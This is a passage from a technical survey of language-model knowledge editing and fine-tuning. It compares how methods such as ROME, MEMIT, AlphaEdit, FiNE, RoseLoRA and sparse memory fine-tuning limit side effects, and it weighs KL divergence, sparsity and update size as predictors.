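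A rank-one adapter adds one outer product to a weight matrix, just as ROME does. But the adapter is trained on thousands of examples of the same kind of bad advice, and ordinary fine-tuning has no equivalent of ROME's C to limit the effect on other topics. Although the adapter can push the matrix's output in only one direction, the model's answers can change on almost any subject if that direction affects general behaviour and many keys trigger it.

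## Which properties of an update predict its side effects?

The best predictor found so far is how much the model's output probabilities change, rather than the size or shape of the weight change. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning on whole tasks, though, and it carries over only partly to editing single facts. Researchers have considered six main properties:

| Property | What it measures |
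|---|---|
| Weight distance | The size of ΔW, such as its norm |
| Sparsity | The share of weights that stay the same |
| Rank | The number of independent directions in ΔW |
| Key overlap | The size of ΔWk for the keys of facts the edit should preserve |
| Activation shift | How far the vectors inside the model move |
| Output change | How far the model's predictions move, for example in KL divergence |

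Simple weight distance, sparsity and rank are calculated from the weight change ΔW alone, so they can't show which texts an update will affect. Key overlap, activation shift and output change are measured on particular texts, so the results depend on which texts the researchers choose.

### Fine-tuning on a whole task

Shenfeld and colleagues compared most of these properties in *RL's Razor*, a study of why models forget less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. When both methods reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the earlier abilities.

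Comparing predictors takes many runs, so they switched to a three-layer image classifier. They first trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The fine-tuning task was to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different sets of predictions could be fully correct. They collected about 500 results for each of five training methods.

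The property that worked best was the forward KL divergence, averaged over inputs from the new task:

KL(p₀‖p) = Σ p₀(y) log(p₀(y)/p(y))

Here p₀(y) is the original model's probability for output y, and p(y) is the fine-tuned model's. Suppose the original model gives "2" and "4" a probability of 50% each, and the fine-tuned one gives "2" 99% and "4" 1%. Both models would classify an even digit correctly, but the forward KL is 1.61. Swapping p₀ and p gives the reverse KL, which is 0.64. Forward KL is large when fine-tuning nearly eliminates an output that the original model considered likely.

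Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve for each property. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Property | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between predictions | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between predictions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
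| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Sparsity, rank | No score |

The Fisher-weighted distance counts a change to a weight more heavily if the model's predictions are sensitive to that weight. It used inputs from the old task, but explained much less of the forgetting than forward KL, which used only inputs from the new task.

Sparsity and rank have no score because all the updates had full rank and their sparsity came from 16-bit rounding. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a sparser or lower-rank update would have caused less forgetting.

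A further test suggests that the link between KL and forgetting is more than a correlation. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers usually chose labels arbitrarily, for example by labelling every even digit "0". They also tried drawing labels from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the original model's predictions, which keeps the original proportions among the correct labels. With these labels, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. KLOD similarly improved locality by preserving the proportions among the answers other than the new one.

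In the language models, forward KL explained less of the forgetting, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They also say they can't yet explain why a larger KL on the new task disrupts earlier knowledge.

### Does the KL result apply to single facts?

The KL result from Shenfeld and colleagues probably doesn't apply in the same form to an edit that changes one fact. The "new task" is then a single prompt, and the edit has to change the model's predictions there. In the ROME paper's tests on GPT-J, fine-tuning and ROME both made the new answer more probable than the old one almost every time, but fine-tuning's locality was far lower. The two methods' KL on the edited prompt may be too similar to explain such a large gap. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test ROME, MEMIT or MEND.

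The KL divergence on unrelated prompts would be more informative, but it measures the side effects themselves rather than predicting them. It is still useful for training an editor, as an experiment by De Cao and colleagues shows. They trained one version of KnowledgeEditor with a limit on the KL divergence on other inputs, and another with a limit on the L2 norm of the weight change. They tightened both limits by a fifth whenever more than 90% of edits succeeded.

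| Task | Limit on | Edit success | Other predictions kept | Success on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (BERT) | Weight change | 99.10% | 45.10% | 99.01% |
| Fact-checking (BERT) | KL | 98.80% | 98.14% | 82.69% |
| Question answering (BART) | Weight change | 99.10% | 46.66% | 99.24% |
| Question answering (BART) | KL | 94.65% | 98.73% | 92.06% |

Fact-checking has only two labels, so choosing labels at random would keep about 50% of predictions, more than the 45% the editor kept. The editor's high scores on paraphrases are also less impressive because it changed most of the other answers too.

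Small weight changes don't always have widespread effects. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned all layers with a limit on each weight's change, the models kept about 95% of their other predictions. The difference may be that an editor trained to make small but effective changes tends to change the weights to which the model is most sensitive, and many inputs depend on those weights.

On fact-checking, the KL-limited version that also trained on paraphrases made most of its errors on claims where the model had been close to undecided, so a small disturbance was enough to change the label. The same output change can therefore alter more or fewer answers, depending on how confident the model was.

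### Activation shifts after editing and fine-tuning

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited models with MEMIT or AlphaEdit and then fine-tuned them on 170,000 commonsense questions. They measured how far each layer's activations moved on prompts about the edited facts and on prompts from the fine-tuning tasks.

| Model | Average shift, editing | Average shift, fine-tuning after editing | Largest shift, editing | Largest shift, fine-tuning after editing |
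|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| GPT-J | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Llama 2 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Fine-tuning caused larger shifts on average and affected more layers, but editing caused the largest single shifts in GPT-J and Llama 2. The exact figures are doubtful, because the average shift reported for GPT-J after editing, 0.14, is lower than the reported minimum of 0.16.

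This is also not a fair comparison of side effects, because fine-tuning taught the models a set of tasks while editing changed individual facts. Some of the activation shift was therefore intended. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the unedited Llama 2's average score on those tasks from 1.8% to about 80%.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning has to change the edited weights to erase an edit. They made 100 CounterFact edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, which succeeded in 96% of cases, and then fine-tuned the model with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. Edit success was 98% after fine-tuning all layers, 66% after fine-tuning only the edited layers, and 72% after fine-tuning only the other layers. The pattern was the same with 1,000 edits (91%, 58% and 60%).

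Two updates can interfere even if they have no weights in common. The fine-tuning that spread its changes most widely erased the fewest edits, but this doesn't always hold. In a test on GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits, fine-tuning only the edited layers did the least damage.

### How AlphaEdit protects directions

Key overlap is the property that editors such as ROME and MEMIT try to control, by using C to limit the average disturbance to ordinary keys. *AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a stricter version of this idea. It aims to leave the most common directions among the keys completely undisturbed, even if that means changing every weight in the matrix. It works in four steps:

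1. Run the model on a fixed sample of text and collect the keys as the columns of K₀.
2. Find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which is C apart from its scale. They are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures how large the sampled keys are in that direction.
3. Put the directions with eigenvalues above a threshold, τ, in the columns of a matrix U. The projector P = I − UUᵀ removes these directions from any vector and keeps the rest.
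4. Find the update that minimises ‖ΔW K₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔW Kₚ‖² + λ‖ΔW‖², subject to ΔW U = 0.

The first term stores the new facts, whose keys and residuals are K₁ and R. The second protects earlier edits, whose keys are Kₚ, and the third limits the size of the update. AlphaEdit drops MEMIT's penalty for disturbing K₀, because the projection is supposed to protect those keys already.

For the first edit of a single fact, with key k and residual r, the solution is

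ΔW = r(Pk)ᵀ / (λ + kᵀPk)

This is a rank-one update, like ROME's, but it uses Pk instead of C⁻¹k. C⁻¹ shrinks or enlarges each direction depending on how common it is, while P removes the common directions and weights the rest equally.

In the earlier example, the key was (2, 0.1, −0.05, 0) and the diagonal of C was (4, 0.01, 0.0025, 1). If P removes only the first direction, Pk is (0, 0.1, −0.05, 0). With λ close to zero, the update doesn't change the output for the common key (2, 0, 0, 0), whereas ROME's update adds a third of the residual to it. But the update still adds four times the residual to the output for the rare key (0, 0, −1, 0), so protecting one direction fully doesn't guarantee locality in the others.

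The projection P guarantees protection only for the directions it removes, although *AlphaEdit* presents it as a guarantee that preserved knowledge stays unaffected. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that AlphaEdit computes P only once, from a fixed sample of keys.

Verma and colleagues point out that projection also weakens the edit itself when the key of the edited fact lies largely in the protected directions. With λ = 0.1 in the example, the edit adds 11% of the residual to the output for its own key, compared with 98% without projection.

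### Is the projection responsible for AlphaEdit's results?

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that AlphaEdit's results come mainly from the penalty on the size of the update. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a key has 14,336 numbers, but only a few dozen directions exceed the default threshold, so the projector is almost the identity matrix. For a single fact, this makes the update nearly proportional to rkᵀ, with the same column pattern as a plain gradient step.

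They tested this in three ways:

- Removing the projector while keeping the same λ hardly changed edit success, paraphrase generalisation or locality over most of the range of λ.
- Keeping the projector and raising λ from 0.00001 to 10 greatly improved all three.
- Lowering τ, so that the projector removed more directions, improved locality but sharply reduced edit success and paraphrase generalisation.

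Their own editor, FisherEdit, has no projector. It replaces λ‖ΔW‖² with a penalty that depends on each weight's importance, F, which is the average squared gradient of the loss for that weight over 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The theoretical reason is that, for small updates, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

KL ≈ ½ Σ Fᵢⱼ (ΔWᵢⱼ)²

FisherEdit therefore uses the weighted distance between the old and new weights to estimate how much the model's outputs change. The estimate ignores interactions between weights and is reliable only for small updates, which may be why a similar measure explained only 58% of the forgetting in the image task.

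The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 successive CounterFact edits. "Uniform penalty" is FisherEdit with every weight treated as equally important.

| Method | Edit success | Paraphrase generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 48.00% | 47.64% | 52.52% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.79% | 90.15% | 73.25% |
| Uniform penalty | 99.90% | 91.02% | 72.22% |
| FisherEdit | 99.90% | 90.92% | 75.68% |

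The uniform penalty almost matches AlphaEdit without projection, which supports Yang and colleagues' argument. Taking each weight's importance into account adds another 3.5 points of locality. All three methods also protect the keys of earlier edits, so the size penalty alone doesn't explain the large gap between them and MEMIT.

### How many directions need protection?

A stronger projector can make a large difference in longer series of edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how the variation in keys is distributed over directions in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*. In Llama-3-8B, the 21 strongest directions accounted for 10% of the variation, but it took 1,472 to account for 50% and 9,104 to account for 90%. A projector that removes only a few dozen directions therefore probably leaves most of the variation unprotected, which is consistent with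 what Yang and colleagues found.

Liu and colleagues' editor, GEDIT, removes enough directions to cover a chosen share of the variation and adjusts λ for each fact. They added each feature separately to three other editors and made up to 10,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time, to Llama-3-8B. HSE is a version of MEMIT that protects earlier edits, and EMMET is the batch version of ROME. They checked edit success and locality every 1,000 edits, and the table shows when these had fallen to zero.

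| Editor | Original version | With GEDIT's treatment of directions | With adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 2,000 edits | Still working after 10,000 | 5,000 edits |
| HSE | 7,000 edits | 10,000 edits | Still working after 10,000 |
| EMMET | 2,000 edits | 4,000 edits | Still working after 10,000 |

For AlphaEdit, the stronger projector helped more than the adaptive λ. With that projector, edit success was 77.8% and locality was 10.1% after 10,000 edits. The locality test is strict, and even the unedited GPT-J scores only 14.3%. These results conflict with the view that stronger projection only improves locality by reducing edit success, at least over a series of edits ten times as long as the one Yang and colleagues tested.

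The adaptive λ helped HSE and EMMET more, possibly because these editors already use C to limit the disturbance in common directions, while AlphaEdit depends on a projector that removes very few of those directions. In this test, though, Liu and colleagues only replaced the C in HSE and EMMET with a simplified estimate, without adding a projector.

### Why total disturbance is not enough

Liu and colleagues also tested key overlap directly by tracking ‖ΔW K₀‖², the total disturbance to the sampled keys, over 10,000 edits. GEDIT disturbed these keys more than HSE did early in the series for Llama-3-8B and late in the series for GPT-J, but its locality was better in both cases. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GEDIT's complete protection of the strongest directions. The two editors also choose λ differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that protection.

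How strongly an edit changes the output for its own key matters too. For a single fact, MEMIT adds the following share of the residual:

E / (1 + E), where E = kᵀC⁻¹k / λ

Liu and colleagues call E the edit's "editability" and use a similar quantity for GEDIT. Over 10,000 CounterFact edits with a fixed λ, facts with low editability were often hard to change, but editing them did little damage to unrelated answers. Facts with high editability were easier to change, but editing them did more damage. The adaptive λ gives every fact the same editability. At E = 2, for example, each edit adds two thirds of its residual.

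Low disturbance can therefore mean only that an edit is weak, so comparisons of side effects need to hold edit success constant.

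## Does making updates sparser reduce side effects?

Making updates sparser often reduces side effects, but most experiments that do this also make the update smaller or weaker, or move it to different weights. Any of these changes could reduce side effects on its own. The experiments still test the effect of sparsity better than comparisons between methods such as ROME and fine-tuning, because researchers change the sparsity on purpose and keep more of the method the same.

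### Deleting entries

Suppose we set a randomly chosen share p of the entries in an update matrix to zero. For every key k, the change in the output, ΔWk, shrinks on average to (1 − p) times its original size, so the edit and its side effects weaken together. Dividing the remaining entries by (1 − p) restores the average change for every key, so the sparser update has, on average, the same effect on every text as the original.

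*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which deletes random entries from a fine-tuned model's update and scales up the rest. The models often kept their new abilities with 90% of the entries deleted. This suggests that most of the changes to the weights are redundant, but it doesn't show that they do harm. Deleting 90% of the entries and rescaling the rest also increases the update's norm to about 3.2 times its original size.

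Random deletion works well only because the update is spread across many entries. If 10,000 entries contribute equally to an output, deleting 90% of them and rescaling the rest typically changes the sum by 3%. With only five entries, the typical change is 134%.

Other researchers go further and choose which fine-tuned weights to keep. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding that as little as 0.01% of a model's parameters can account for its performance on a fine-tuned task.

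So if sparsity reduces side effects, the benefit must come largely from which entries are kept. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RECT, an add-on for editors such as ROME and MEMIT. After the editor computes an edit as usual, RECT divides each entry of ΔW by the original weight and keeps only the entries where this ratio is largest. It sets the rest to zero and doesn't rescale the entries it keeps.

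In tests on GPT-2 XL and the first Llama 7B model, keeping 40% of the entries preserved more than 94% of edit success and paraphrase generalisation while improving locality. Keeping 20% could damage the edit. RECT worked better than keeping a random 40%, so the choice of entries mattered. The edited models also did better on most general tasks, including summarisation and question answering, though not on sentiment analysis.

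But RECT makes the update smaller as well as sparser, and Gu and colleagues attribute the edited model's better general abilities partly to the smaller change. They didn't compare RECT with a full update scaled down to the same norm.

They also suggest that ROME's updates are quite sparse to begin with, because only 20% of the entries changed by more than 7.7% of the original weight, and only 10% by more than 17.1%. These figures are weak evidence of sparsity, because a diffuse update would give nearly the same ones. If the weights and the update were both Gaussian noise, with the update 2.5% as large, the shares would be 20% and 9%. Some of the original weights would be close to zero, so even a small change to them would be relatively large.

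RECT's benefit seems to disappear in large batches. When Chen and colleagues edited 2,000 CounterFact facts at once in GPT-2 XL, 62.9% of unrelated prompts kept the same top prediction under MEMIT, and 63.2% did with RECT. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 41.9% and 41.6%.

### Making the rows sparse

The penalty that Chen and colleagues add to MEMIT, called Sparse Target Optimization, acts on the residual r in the single-fact update r vᵀ. It is an L1 term in the loss that MEMIT uses to find its target:

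λ₁(|r₁| + |r₂| + …)

This makes the rows of the update sparser, while every column keeps the same share of it.

The expected benefit is less interference between edits. For two facts, a and b, the overlap between their updates is

⟨ΔWₐ, ΔW_b⟩ = (rₐᵀr_b)(vₐᵀv_b)

If the two residuals have few large entries in common, the first factor is usually small. But sparse residuals can still overlap heavily if their large entries are in the same few positions.

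The table shows the results of raising the penalty, with 2,000 CounterFact facts edited in one batch. Edit success and paraphrase generalisation require the model to write the exact answer. KL is the divergence from the original model's predictions, so lower is better.

| Model | λ₁ | Edit success | Paraphrase generalisation | KL | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0 (MEMIT) | 75.0% | 43.3% | 0.85 | 62.9% |
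| GPT-2 XL | 0.0003 | 95.8% | 60.0% | 0.97 | 63.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.0006 | 93.6% | 53.7% | 0.85 | 65.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.0009 | 87.6% | 46.3% | 0.76 | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 (MEMIT) | 92.3% | 70.4% | 2.23 | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.0003 | 99.9% | 71.7% | 0.65 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.0006 | 99.4% | 66.5% | 0.62 | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.0009 | 98.3% | 62.0% | 0.47 | 82.8% |

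In Qwen, the smallest penalty greatly improved locality and made more edits succeed. In GPT-2 XL, it mainly helped edits succeed, and KL divergence rose slightly. Raising the penalty beyond that improved locality in both models, but fewer edits carried over to paraphrases.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from sparsity, because the L1 penalty also shrinks the residual. For any other text, the edit changes the output by r(vᵀk′), so a shorter r disturbs it less whether or not r is sparse. In Qwen, the average size of rₐᵀr_b fell from 541 to 251. Shortening every residual by 32%, without making them sparser, would have caused the same drop.

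Chen and colleagues argue against this explanation. The largest entries of r kept their size while the small ones shrank, and they report that strengthening MEMIT's existing L2 penalty, which shrinks the whole residual, made the results worse. They give no figures for that comparison, although it is the most important one. Other researchers had already raised MEMIT's success over 10,000 edits by penalising the size of its updates, so an improvement in both success and locality doesn't by itself indicate that sparsity is the cause.

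### Editing only a few columns

FiNE tests the column version of the sparsity hypothesis in ordinary language models. For each token of the old answer, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, give every neuron (one entry of the key and the column of W₂ it multiplies) a score:

score = kᵢ × (how strongly column i promotes the token)

The method takes kᵢ from the last token of the prompt, selects the highest-scoring neurons (about 20 per fact in GPT-J), and trains a vector to add to each neuron's column of weights. In Llama 2 7B, this changes about 97,000 weights on average, compared with 45 million for ROME.

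The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on KnowEdit's counterfactual Wikidata facts. "Aliases" measures edit success when the question uses another name for the subject. Locality here is measured on other facts about the same subject, which ROME is known to damage.

| Method | Edit success | Aliases | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 27.0% | 27.8% | – | 583.3 |
| ROME, layer 5 | 98.7% | 72.2% | 49.1% | 577.3 |
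| FiNE, layer 5 only | 99.0% | 73.7% | 80.2% | 570.5 |
| FiNE, layer 25 only | 100% | 85.8% | 95.4% | 556.3 |
| FiNE, any layer except the last few | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% | 542.3 |
| The same, with random neurons | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% | 560.6 |

The two edits to layer 5 make the fairest comparison. They succeeded about equally often, even with aliases, but FiNE's locality was 31 points higher. This is some of the best evidence in an ordinary model that changing fewer columns reduces side effects.

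ROME also ties the new answer to the subject's name, whereas FiNE trains its vectors on the whole prompt, so FiNE's edit can depend more on the relation. Training vectors for all 11,008 columns of layer 5 with FiNE's loss would separate this advantage from the effect of sparsity.

The results with random neurons also make it doubtful that FiNE works by finding where the fact is stored. In Llama 2, editing random neurons gave nearly the same edit success and locality as editing the neurons FiNE chose. The main difference was in success on aliases, which fell from 89.8% to 73.9%. In GPT-J, using random neurons reduced edit success more, from 99.8% to 85.6%, while locality stayed at about 85%.

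Pan and colleagues also varied the number of neurons edited per token from 1 to 20. With more neurons, edits generally carried over better to related questions, but locality tended to fall slightly. Editing fewer neurons may therefore help locality partly by limiting how far the edit generalizes, even to related questions.

FiNE did worse than ROME on fluency, however, producing more repetitive text even though it changed far fewer weights. Its fluency score fell much further, to 407.9, when it could also edit the last few layers. A very sparse update can evidently still damage the model's writing if it changes the wrong layers.

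### A memory built for editing

The clearest test of how the number of changed columns affects side effects comes from a model designed for the purpose. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) trained small transformers on about 40,000 invented facts. One of them reads repeatedly from a shared memory of 128 small MLPs, called experts. It relies almost entirely on one expert for each fact, and about 312 facts share each expert.

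An expert stores its output vectors as 320 rows, which have the same function as the columns of W₂. To edit a fact, Niu changes only the m rows that the fact's key activates most strongly. The table gives the mean result over five training runs, with the range in brackets.

| Rows changed | Direct edit success | Other facts in the same expert that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 15% (6–30%) |
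| 4 | 100% | 32% (19–39%) |
| 22 | 100% | 67% (59–77%) |
| 320 | 100% | 86% (78–92%) |

This experiment isolates the effect of the number of rows far better than a comparison between two editors does, because the expert, the fact and the direction of the change stayed the same. Changing one row instead of all 320 reduced the damage to nearby facts almost sixfold, with no visible drawback. The edits also carried over about equally well to questions that combine the edited fact with another one.

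One difference remains, and it concerns how strongly each edit acts. If S is the set of chosen rows and k_S contains the matching entries of the key, the update to row j is

α · (kⱼ/‖k_S‖) · d

where d is a vector of length one that points from the old answer towards the new one. The norm of the whole update is α however many rows it covers. But it changes the output for the edited fact by α‖k_S‖, which grows with the number of rows. If the largest entry of the key is a fifth as long as the whole key, the 320-row edit pushes the output five times as far as the one-row edit with the same α.

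The 320-row edit may be stronger than necessary. We can't tell from the direct success rate, which is already 100% with one row. Niu chose α by raising it until the direct edit succeeded, so a natural control would be to reduce α to the lowest value that works for each number of rows.

This equation also shows that an update with fewer rows must have a larger norm to change the output for the edited fact by the same amount. The increase is small if one entry dominates the key and large if its entries are similar in size. With 100 equal entries, a one-row edit needs ten times the norm of an edit to all 100 rows.

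Facts that resembled the edited one were more likely to change. Among the other facts in the same expert, one-row edits changed 5% of those whose internal vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with the edited fact's vector, and 50% of those with a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. In a separate test on 50 unrelated facts, 1.5% changed with 128 experts and 4.7% with 13 larger ones, so dividing the memory more finely also reduced side effects.

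In the same study, Niu also edited an ordinary transformer, changing four columns by default. None of the 50 unrelated facts changed, which is better than in the memory model. That result is less impressive because the transformer gave the right new answer to only 1.4% of the two-step questions that depended on the edited fact, compared with 86% for the memory model.

Niu describes the work as a controlled study of a mechanism and doesn't claim that the results generalise to pretrained language models. The memory stores each fact in an identifiable place, which GPT-J and Llama don't clearly do.

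### Sparse fine-tuning

*RoseLoRA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes fine-tuning sparse in ordinary models. LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the update. That product is normally dense, and it can stay dense even if B and A are sparse overall. *RoseLoRA* therefore prunes each column of B and each row of A separately. It keeps the entries with the largest product of weight and gradient, which roughly measures how much the loss would rise without them.

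If a share s of each row and column is zero, and the rank is n, at least this share of the update must be zero:

1 − n(1 − s)²

The knowledge-editing experiments used rank 4 and s = 0.95, so at least 99% of the entries stay at zero. On KnowEdit's recent Wikidata facts, the sparse updates had 98.4% edit success and 83.4% locality. AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant with dense updates, had 65.6% and 55.8%.

But RoseLoRA's editing version also limits the squared norms of A and B to 0.003 each, so the norm of BA can't exceed 0.003 in any matrix. That is about a thousandth of the norm estimated earlier for a single ROME edit to Llama 2. RoseLoRA's good locality could easily come from this limit, and Wang and colleagues don't report results with the limit but without the sparsity.

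The forgetting tests are more informative because the listed settings for those tasks include no norm limit. The table shows accuracy on TriviaQA before and after fine-tuning on other tasks, along with the guaranteed share of zeros.

| Model and training data | Zeros, at least | Before | After LoRA | After RoseLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, commonsense | 42% | 48.6% | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 7B, mathematics | 42% | 48.6% | 30.5% | 51.3% |
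| Llama 2 7B, instructions | 28% | 52.5% | 23.5% | 30.1% |

RoseLoRA learned the new tasks about as well as LoRA or better, so it didn't avoid forgetting simply by learning less. But its updates were much less sparse here than in the editing tests, and it still lost 22 points after instruction training.

The two methods may also have trained different matrices. RoseLoRA changed only the query and value matrices of attention. At the same rank, dense LoRA on those matrices would train about 0.25% of the model's weights, but the LoRA baseline in the commonsense and mathematics comparisons trained 0.83%. If the forgetting tests used the same baseline, it covered more matrices or had a higher rank than RoseLoRA. A fair test would compare RoseLoRA with and without pruning.

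### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Sparse memory fine-tuning also greatly reduced forgetting, but it needs a special architecture. Lin and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a memory of one million slots replaces the MLP in the middle layer. Each token reads only 128 slots at most. During fine-tuning, the method changes only the stored vectors in a small number of slots, which it chooses by the score

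(share of this batch's reads) × log((N + 1)/(n + 1))

N is the number of background batches of ordinary text, and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. With 1,000 background batches, the logarithm is 6.9 for a slot that no batch used and 0 for a slot that every batch used. The method therefore favors slots that matter for the new fact and little else, much as ROME uses C to avoid common directions.

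The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, updating 500 slots at each step. Its score on Natural Questions then fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning of an ordinary model with the same training data. It learned at least as many of the new facts as the models trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

Two comparisons within the memory model help to explain the result:

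- Updating every slot that the batch had read caused more forgetting than updating only the top-scoring ones, with similar learning. This supports sparser updates.
- Updating the same number of slots, but choosing those with the most reads, also caused more forgetting. The difference grew when the researchers updated only 50 slots. This supports a better choice of weights, since the number of slots was the same.

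The headline figures also reflect different optimisers, with SGD used for the memory model and AdamW for full fine-tuning and LoRA. Lin and colleagues report that the memory model still forgot less when all three methods used AdamW, so the optimiser explains only part of the gap. Switching to SGD reduced the memory model's forgetting further but did not similarly help full fine-tuning or LoRA.

Each step changes few weights, but many steps together can change a large share of them. If every fact used different slots, 1,000 steps would change half of the memory. For limiting side effects, storing different facts in different slots may matter more than keeping the total number of changed weights low.

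In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added such memories to an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, by replacing three of its MLPs. This damaged the model at first, so they trained the new layers on general conversations before teaching it facts. The model then learned quickly with sparse updates, while full fine-tuning taught it less and consistently made it worse at school mathematics.

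They also compared the original score with one based on KL divergence, which favours slots that a batch uses unusually often. The original score preserved performance on Natural Questions better after training on TriviaQA, but the KL score preserved it better after training on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. They updated the same number of slots with both scores, so these differences come from which slots were updated rather than from sparsity.

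### Controls that would separate the explanations

Updating the same number of different weights tests whether it matters which weights are chosen. Comparing the sparse update with a dense update of equal norm tests whether the size of the update matters. Most of the experiments have at most one of these controls.

| Method | What becomes sparse | Same number, other weights | Dense update of equal norm |
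|---|---|---|---|
| RECT | Single entries | Yes, random entries | No |
| Sparse Target Optimization | Rows | No | No |
| FiNE | Columns | Yes, random neurons | No |
| Edits to Niu's memory | Rows of one expert | No | Only if α stayed the same |
| RoseLoRA | Rows and columns | No | No |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Memory slots | Yes, most-read slots | No |

A third control would match the strength of the edits, for example by stopping each one when the new answer reaches a probability of 90% and then checking that the edits succeed on equally many paraphrases. A sparse update generally needs a larger norm than a dense one to have the same effect, so researchers would need two dense baselines, one with equal strength and one with equal norm. If the sparse update disturbed unrelated answers less than the dense update of equal strength, despite its larger norm, a smaller total change couldn't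 be the reason.
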